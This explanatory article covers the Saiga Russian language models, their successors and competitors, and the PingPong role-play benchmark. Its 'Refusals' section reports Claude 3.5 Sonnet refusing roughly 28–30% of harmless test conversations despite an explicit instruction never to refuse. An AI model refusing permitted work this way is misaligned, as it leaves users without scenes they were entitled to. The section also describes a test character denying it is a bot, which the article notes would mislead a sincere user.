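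The third Nemo version scored 79.9 points on Vikhrmodels' *Ru Arena General*, a Russian leaderboard. Claude 3 Haiku scored 80.7, and Mistral Large, which is about ten times the size of Nemo, scored 80.4. The margins of error are between one and two points, so the three are practically tied. All three models date from 2024, and the ranking doesn't show how Saiga compares with current models.

### Reuse and downloads

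Other developers have trained models on Gusev's data. One is Defetya's *qwen-4B-saiga*, a small Chinese model that its creator thought, after brief use, was better than the Mistral-based Saiga and made no mistakes in grammatical case. In March 2026, another developer released Featherless' *name54/Ru-Gemma3-1B*, an experimental Gemma 3 model trained on a newer Saiga dataset. The Russian benchmark in *Eye of Judgement* (2025) includes answers from the Nemo version of Saiga, among other models.

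Download counts are a poor guide to popularity. In early 2025, the *Saiga* collection listed 317,000 monthly downloads for the Nemo version and 11,400 for Llama 3. Later that year, it listed 197 for Nemo and 402,000 for Llama 3. People's preferences don't change that abruptly, but a few automated systems repeatedly downloading the same files could easily produce such figures. The Llama 3 count was still about 384,000 in April 2026, according to Mixpeek's *saiga_llama3_8b*.

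Downloads of the quantized files are probably a better indicator of individual use, because people download them to run Saiga on their own computers. *saiga_nemo_12b_gguf* had 6,804 monthly downloads in April 2025, and the YandexGPT equivalent had 5,286 that November.

### Vikhr, GigaChat and YandexGPT

Nikolich later led a competing project that addressed what he saw as Saiga's main technical weakness. A LoRA-trained model keeps the original model's tokenizer, and a tokenizer built mainly for English cuts Russian words into many pieces. This slows the model and reduces how much text it can take into account at once. In *Vikhr*, Nikolich, Korolev and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B a new tokenizer, which reduced one short Russian sentence from 13 tokens to 7. They built it from rulm, the text collection Gusev had gathered for a base model.

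A model with a new tokenizer has to relearn much of its Russian. The Vikhr team trained all the parameters on 11 billion tokens of Russian text and then on instructions, about 100,000 of them from Saiga. They found that the first stage could damage the model's reasoning, so they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The whole process took about 1,060 GPU hours on professional hardware, compared with 17 hours on a gaming card. Vikhr also inherited the licensing problem, since its makers used answers from ChatGPT. They later withdrew a workshop version of the paper because of a serious problem with one of its tables.

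GigaChat, from the bank Sber, and YandexGPT were closed commercial services in 2023. In Gusev's own measurements, GigaChat beat YandexGPT and matched ChatGPT, though he warned that the results might not be trustworthy. His caution was justified, because in the MT-Bench test by Kosenko and colleagues, GigaChat scored only 4.03, a point below Gusev's open 13-billion-parameter Saiga 2 and about half of ChatGPT's score.

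That gap in the market has since narrowed, because large companies now release their own models. Yandex released the 8-billion-parameter base model that Gusev used, then its own chat version, which won 62% of Yandex's blind comparisons with a similar Chinese model, according to d-economy.ru. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, a study of Bashkir from October 2026, adapted the base model with LoRA on a quantized model, the same combination as in Saiga. On one classification task, this method scored between 0.33 and 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the best result from prompting alone.

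T-Tech followed Gusev's general approach on an industrial scale. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2026) describes how the company adapted the Chinese model Qwen3-32B with 40 billion tokens of further training and about 500,000 instructions. The paper lists Saiga among the projects that had strengthened open Russian models, but describes the instruction datasets of that generation as usually small, with few reasoning tasks. Open models generated T-pro 2.0's training answers, which avoids OpenAI's terms. On a Russian test of difficult requests, T-pro 2.0 scored 91.1, compared with 61.4 for GigaChat 2 Max and 19.1 for YandexGPT5-Pro. T-Tech ran the comparison, and GigaChat has been updated since.

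Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 and published it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Faisal (2026) reported in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the model has 708 billion parameters and accepts about a million tokens of context. According to the company's press release, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), it can work in the background for hours and complete more than a hundred steps, which makes it a very different product from Gusev's chat assistants. By Gusev's rule of thumb, it needs about 708 GB of memory at 8 bits, or thirty 24 GB cards. Sber also released a version with 37 billion parameters. At 4 bits it takes about 18.5 GB and could run on a single card, but its licence covers only non-commercial use by individuals.

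## The PingPong benchmark and Gusev's public statements on model behaviour

When Gusev compared Saiga with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, he had five Toloka workers judge each pair of answers. Role play is harder to test this way, because a model that plays a character convincingly in its first reply may be dull or out of character by the tenth, and a person would have to talk to each model at length to notice. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) uses language models both to talk to the models being tested and to score the conversations. Gusev posted the paper on 10 September 2024 and last revised it on 9 April 2025.

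### How a test conversation works

One model, the player, takes on a character from a written description. Another, the interrogator, writes the user's messages for an assigned situation. Judge models, used in place of human raters, then score the player on how consistently it stays in character, how entertaining it is and how fluently it writes. Each player has 64 conversations, one for each pairing of eight characters with eight situations. Gusev ran the test in English and in Russian.

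In one of the paper's examples, the user tries to convince the character that it is a bot. The interrogator has a goal but no script, so it can change its approach in response to the character's replies. The player's instructions include "Never refuse to answer". A player that admits to being a language model should lose points for consistency, while one that repeats the same flat denial five times stays in role but should score badly for entertainment. A strong player would respond as the character would, perhaps with scorn or a joke, and carry on with the scene.

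This situation is a good test of acting, but it rewards an in-character answer, which a public service may not want. A real user who asks whether they are talking to a machine may sincerely want to know, in which case that answer would mislead them. PingPong's scores can't be used to distinguish sincere questions from role-play, because its user is always pretending.

In the first version of the benchmark, one model both played the user and judged the player. Version 2 separated the two roles. Real users haven't read the character's full description and aren't scoring each reply, so a model that does both jobs has too much information to behave like a user. The roles also call for different settings, because some randomness makes a simulated user more varied but a score less reliable. Separating the roles allows a cheap model to play the user and several judges to score the same conversation.

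### Agreement with human raters

Gusev checked the judges against five human annotators who rated samples in both languages:

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 250 | 265 |
| Correlation with humans, two judges averaged | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Correlation with humans, best single judge | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The correlations compare rankings. If *d* is the difference between a sample's place in the human ranking and its place in the judges' ranking, and there are *n* samples without ties, then

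$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If a judge ranks four conversations as people did but swaps the top two, the result is 0.8. So a figure of about 0.6 means the judges usually rank a much better conversation higher but often misorder two similar ones.

Averaging two judges helps when they make different mistakes. The gain of 0.05 or 0.06 is modest, and with about 250 samples, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. But the average did better in both languages, and the judges rated the same samples, so the comparison is more reliable than the separate margins suggest.

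The agreement among the annotators looks more worrying. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters actually show, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 0.25 means the annotators disagreed three quarters as much as they would have by chance. The English annotators were not native speakers, which could explain part of the difference between the languages and makes their ratings of English fluency especially doubtful.

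An average of five noisy ratings is more dependable than any one of them, however. If every annotator rated every sample, and alpha is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For five raters, $R$ is about 0.63 in English and 0.72 in Russian, so even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{R}$, or 0.79 and 0.85. Correlations of 0.604 and 0.612 are respectable against those limits. They justify using PingPong to separate strong role players from weak ones, but not to make fine distinctions between neighbours in the ranking.

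### Judges that also compete

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in both languages. It was also one of the two judges, and the other judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, competed too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *PersonaEval* that several earlier studies had found that models tend to favour text from their own family. Gusev averages the two judges' scores to reduce this bias. If one judge gives its own model half a point too much and the other is neutral, the average is still a quarter of a point too high. An appendix to the PingPong paper shows that the ranking changes with the choice of judge, so a close result at the top shouldn't count for much.

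PersonaEval raises a more basic doubt about whether judges can tell who is speaking, which it treats as a prerequisite for assessing how well someone plays a character. Each question contains two consecutive lines of dialogue from a novel, screenplay or educational video. The model is told who spoke the first line and must pick the second speaker from four or five candidates, each with a detailed profile. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time and most others between 40% and 60%, compared with 90.8% for people.

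Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong answers they chose were the characters whose profiles most resembled the right one. They then removed very short lines and every question on which another model, Qwen-max, assigned more than 50% confidence to the correct speaker. This reduced the set from more than 110,000 questions to 28,565. The filter removes questions that a language model found easy but keeps those that people would find easy, so it widens the gap between models and people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it may introduce a systematic bias. The strongest models nearly always had the right speaker among their top two choices.

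A PingPong judge has an easier job because it is told which character the player is supposed to be. A model that fails to pick the speaker from four similar people may still be able to detect when a medieval knight talks like a customer-service assistant. Gusev's comparison with human ratings is more direct evidence, though it is noisy. PersonaEval is more useful for choosing judges. In its tests, models trained to reason at length before answering did better than others, while fine-tuning on role-play data brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse. On that evidence, newer reasoning models should be more reliable PingPong judges than the original pair.

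### How realistic is the simulated user?

Many role-play benchmarks give every model the same written conversation to continue. *RMTBench*, by Xiang, Tang and colleagues, is far more varied than PingPong, with 80 characters and over 8,000 rounds of dialogue in two languages. But its user messages were prepared in advance, so they don't change if a character makes an unexpected joke.

Later work has strengthened the case for testing models in live conversation. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote the character's side twice, once to make it better and once to make it worse, leaving the user's messages and the plot unchanged. Four models then continued the conversations from different points. On a five-point scale, their average score was about 0.21 higher with the improved history than with the original,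 and about 0.13 lower with the worsened one. A test with a fixed history therefore partly scores someone else's writing. PingPong avoids this because each player helps create the conversation on which it is judged.

A weaker point of PingPong is its interrogator, a general-purpose model prompted to play a given kind of user. Such models tend to write polished, story-like messages and to show more patience than people do. Zhu and colleagues instead tried to learn how real users behave. Five volunteers talked to role-playing models and rated their satisfaction at every turn, producing 5,133 labelled messages. For each volunteer, the team fine-tuned a model with LoRA, the method Gusev had used for Saiga, to predict what that person would write next or whether they would leave.

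The researchers then showed a judge a volunteer's actual message beside a simulated one and asked which came from the human. If the two are indistinguishable, the judge chooses wrongly half the time. In a second test, a judge rated from 0 to 100 how well a simulated message matched the volunteer's way of expressing themselves.

| Simulated user | Share of judgments fooled | Match with the person |
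|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, without preparation | 0.2% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, instructed to act as a user | 18.0% | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with a profile of the person | 24.2% | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, fine-tuned on the person's messages | 56.1% | 77.6 |

The second row is closest to PingPong's method. The table mixes two underlying models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but a profile alone clearly did little to make the model pass as human. For one volunteer, the fine-tuned simulation exceeded the target. The judge picked it as the human 68% of the time, more often than it picked the real volunteer.

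PingPong's ranking may still be right, since every player faces the same artificial user. But Gusev's validation couldn't have revealed the problem, because his annotators rated conversations in which a model had already written the user's side. The same gap exists outside role play. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues found no systematic study of whether simulated users can reliably stand in for real ones, and assembled 909 annotated conversations between people and language models to examine the question.

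The full benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, called PALATE, also avoids a single ranking. Scores from a guide based on each volunteer's earlier ratings matched that person's satisfaction in new conversations better than scores from a general guide. Some people enjoy a relationship that develops slowly, while others want conflict at once. The five simulated users had different favourites among the 16 models they talked to. Some of the low agreement among Gusev's annotators was probably due to carelessness or trouble with English, but people with different tastes will disagree about entertainment even when they rate carefully. PingPong's average score may therefore not reflect any actual reader's taste.

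To be realistic, PALATE needs about a thousand labelled messages from each person it imitates. Its main test used 1,600 conversations, and its five volunteers are too few to represent the users of any large service. PingPong needs no personal data, and a developer can test a new model with it in 64 conversations.

PingPong's situations also matched only about 30% of a sample of real use when Gusev compared the two, so a model could lead the benchmark and still do badly at much of what people ask of role-playing models. This weakness is easier to fix than the doubts about the user and the judges, because the interrogator improvises and adding a situation takes a short description instead of a new set of dialogues.

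### Refusals

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first even though it refused to answer or continue in 28% of its English conversations and 30% of its Russian ones, or about 18 and 19 of the 64 in each language. Anyone choosing a model for a role-playing service in 2024 would have had to consider the refusal rate along with the ranking, since a user whose scene breaks off gets little benefit from the quality of the other scenes. These figures describe a 2024 model and don't show how often current ones refuse.

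Gusev wrote that there was no reason for these refusals. The paper's ethics statement accepts mature content in role play when the users are consenting adults, so the limit he set depends on who is taking part. He had also explicitly instructed the player never to refuse, so the model wasn't merely being careful in the absence of guidance.

Gusev had shown the same dislike of restrictions a year earlier. In the 2023 article that prog.world translated, he preferred Sber's GigaChat to YandexGPT at least partly because it didn't censor a large share of requests. To show what an early Russian model could do, he also included a question that ChatGPT would have censored. He could be sure the question wasn't in the model's training data because ChatGPT had generated that data. His later practice fits these remarks, since some Saiga models start from copies of existing models that other developers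 had altered to refuse less often.

The case for caution rests on something a benchmark leaves out. PingPong's user is a language model, so a harmful reply hurts nobody and a refusal can only count as a failure. A companion service talks to people whose age and state of mind it mostly can't verify, and some of them come for emotional comfort. Suppose that a needless refusal costs *C*, a harmful reply costs *H*, and the probability that a given request would lead to harm is *p*. Refusing is the better policy when

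$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the harm is a hundred times as bad as the disappointment, the threshold is just under 1%. A company could therefore be right to refuse many requests that turn out to be innocent. Requiring users to be consenting adults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the service has to find out whether they are.

By the same reasoning, refusing is not justified where *p* is practically zero. Ending a scene because a user teases a fictional character about being a bot makes no one safer. Gusev's complaint is therefore strong for harmless situations and weaker as a general rule for products open to everyone. A service that checks ages and lets adults choose what they see can reasonably refuse less than one that has no information about its users.

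### Articles and talks

Most of Gusev's public writing explains how to build things. His GitHub profile links to a series on automatic summarisation and a guide to analysing word forms with a neural network, both on Habr. It also lists a Medium post about EMNLP 2022, a large NLP conference, and two Notion pieces, *Yet another language model?* and *Beyond OpenAI CLIP*. A YouTube recording, whose Russian title means "How to teach a neural network to generate poems", accompanies a Habr article of the same name. He also spoke about his Russian language models at DataFest, a data science event, and the 2023 article links to the video and slides.

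In that article, Gusev said he had no Telegram channel. His profile now lists one, @senior_augur, along with a Habr essay whose title means "On the 'inflated bubble' of neural networks".
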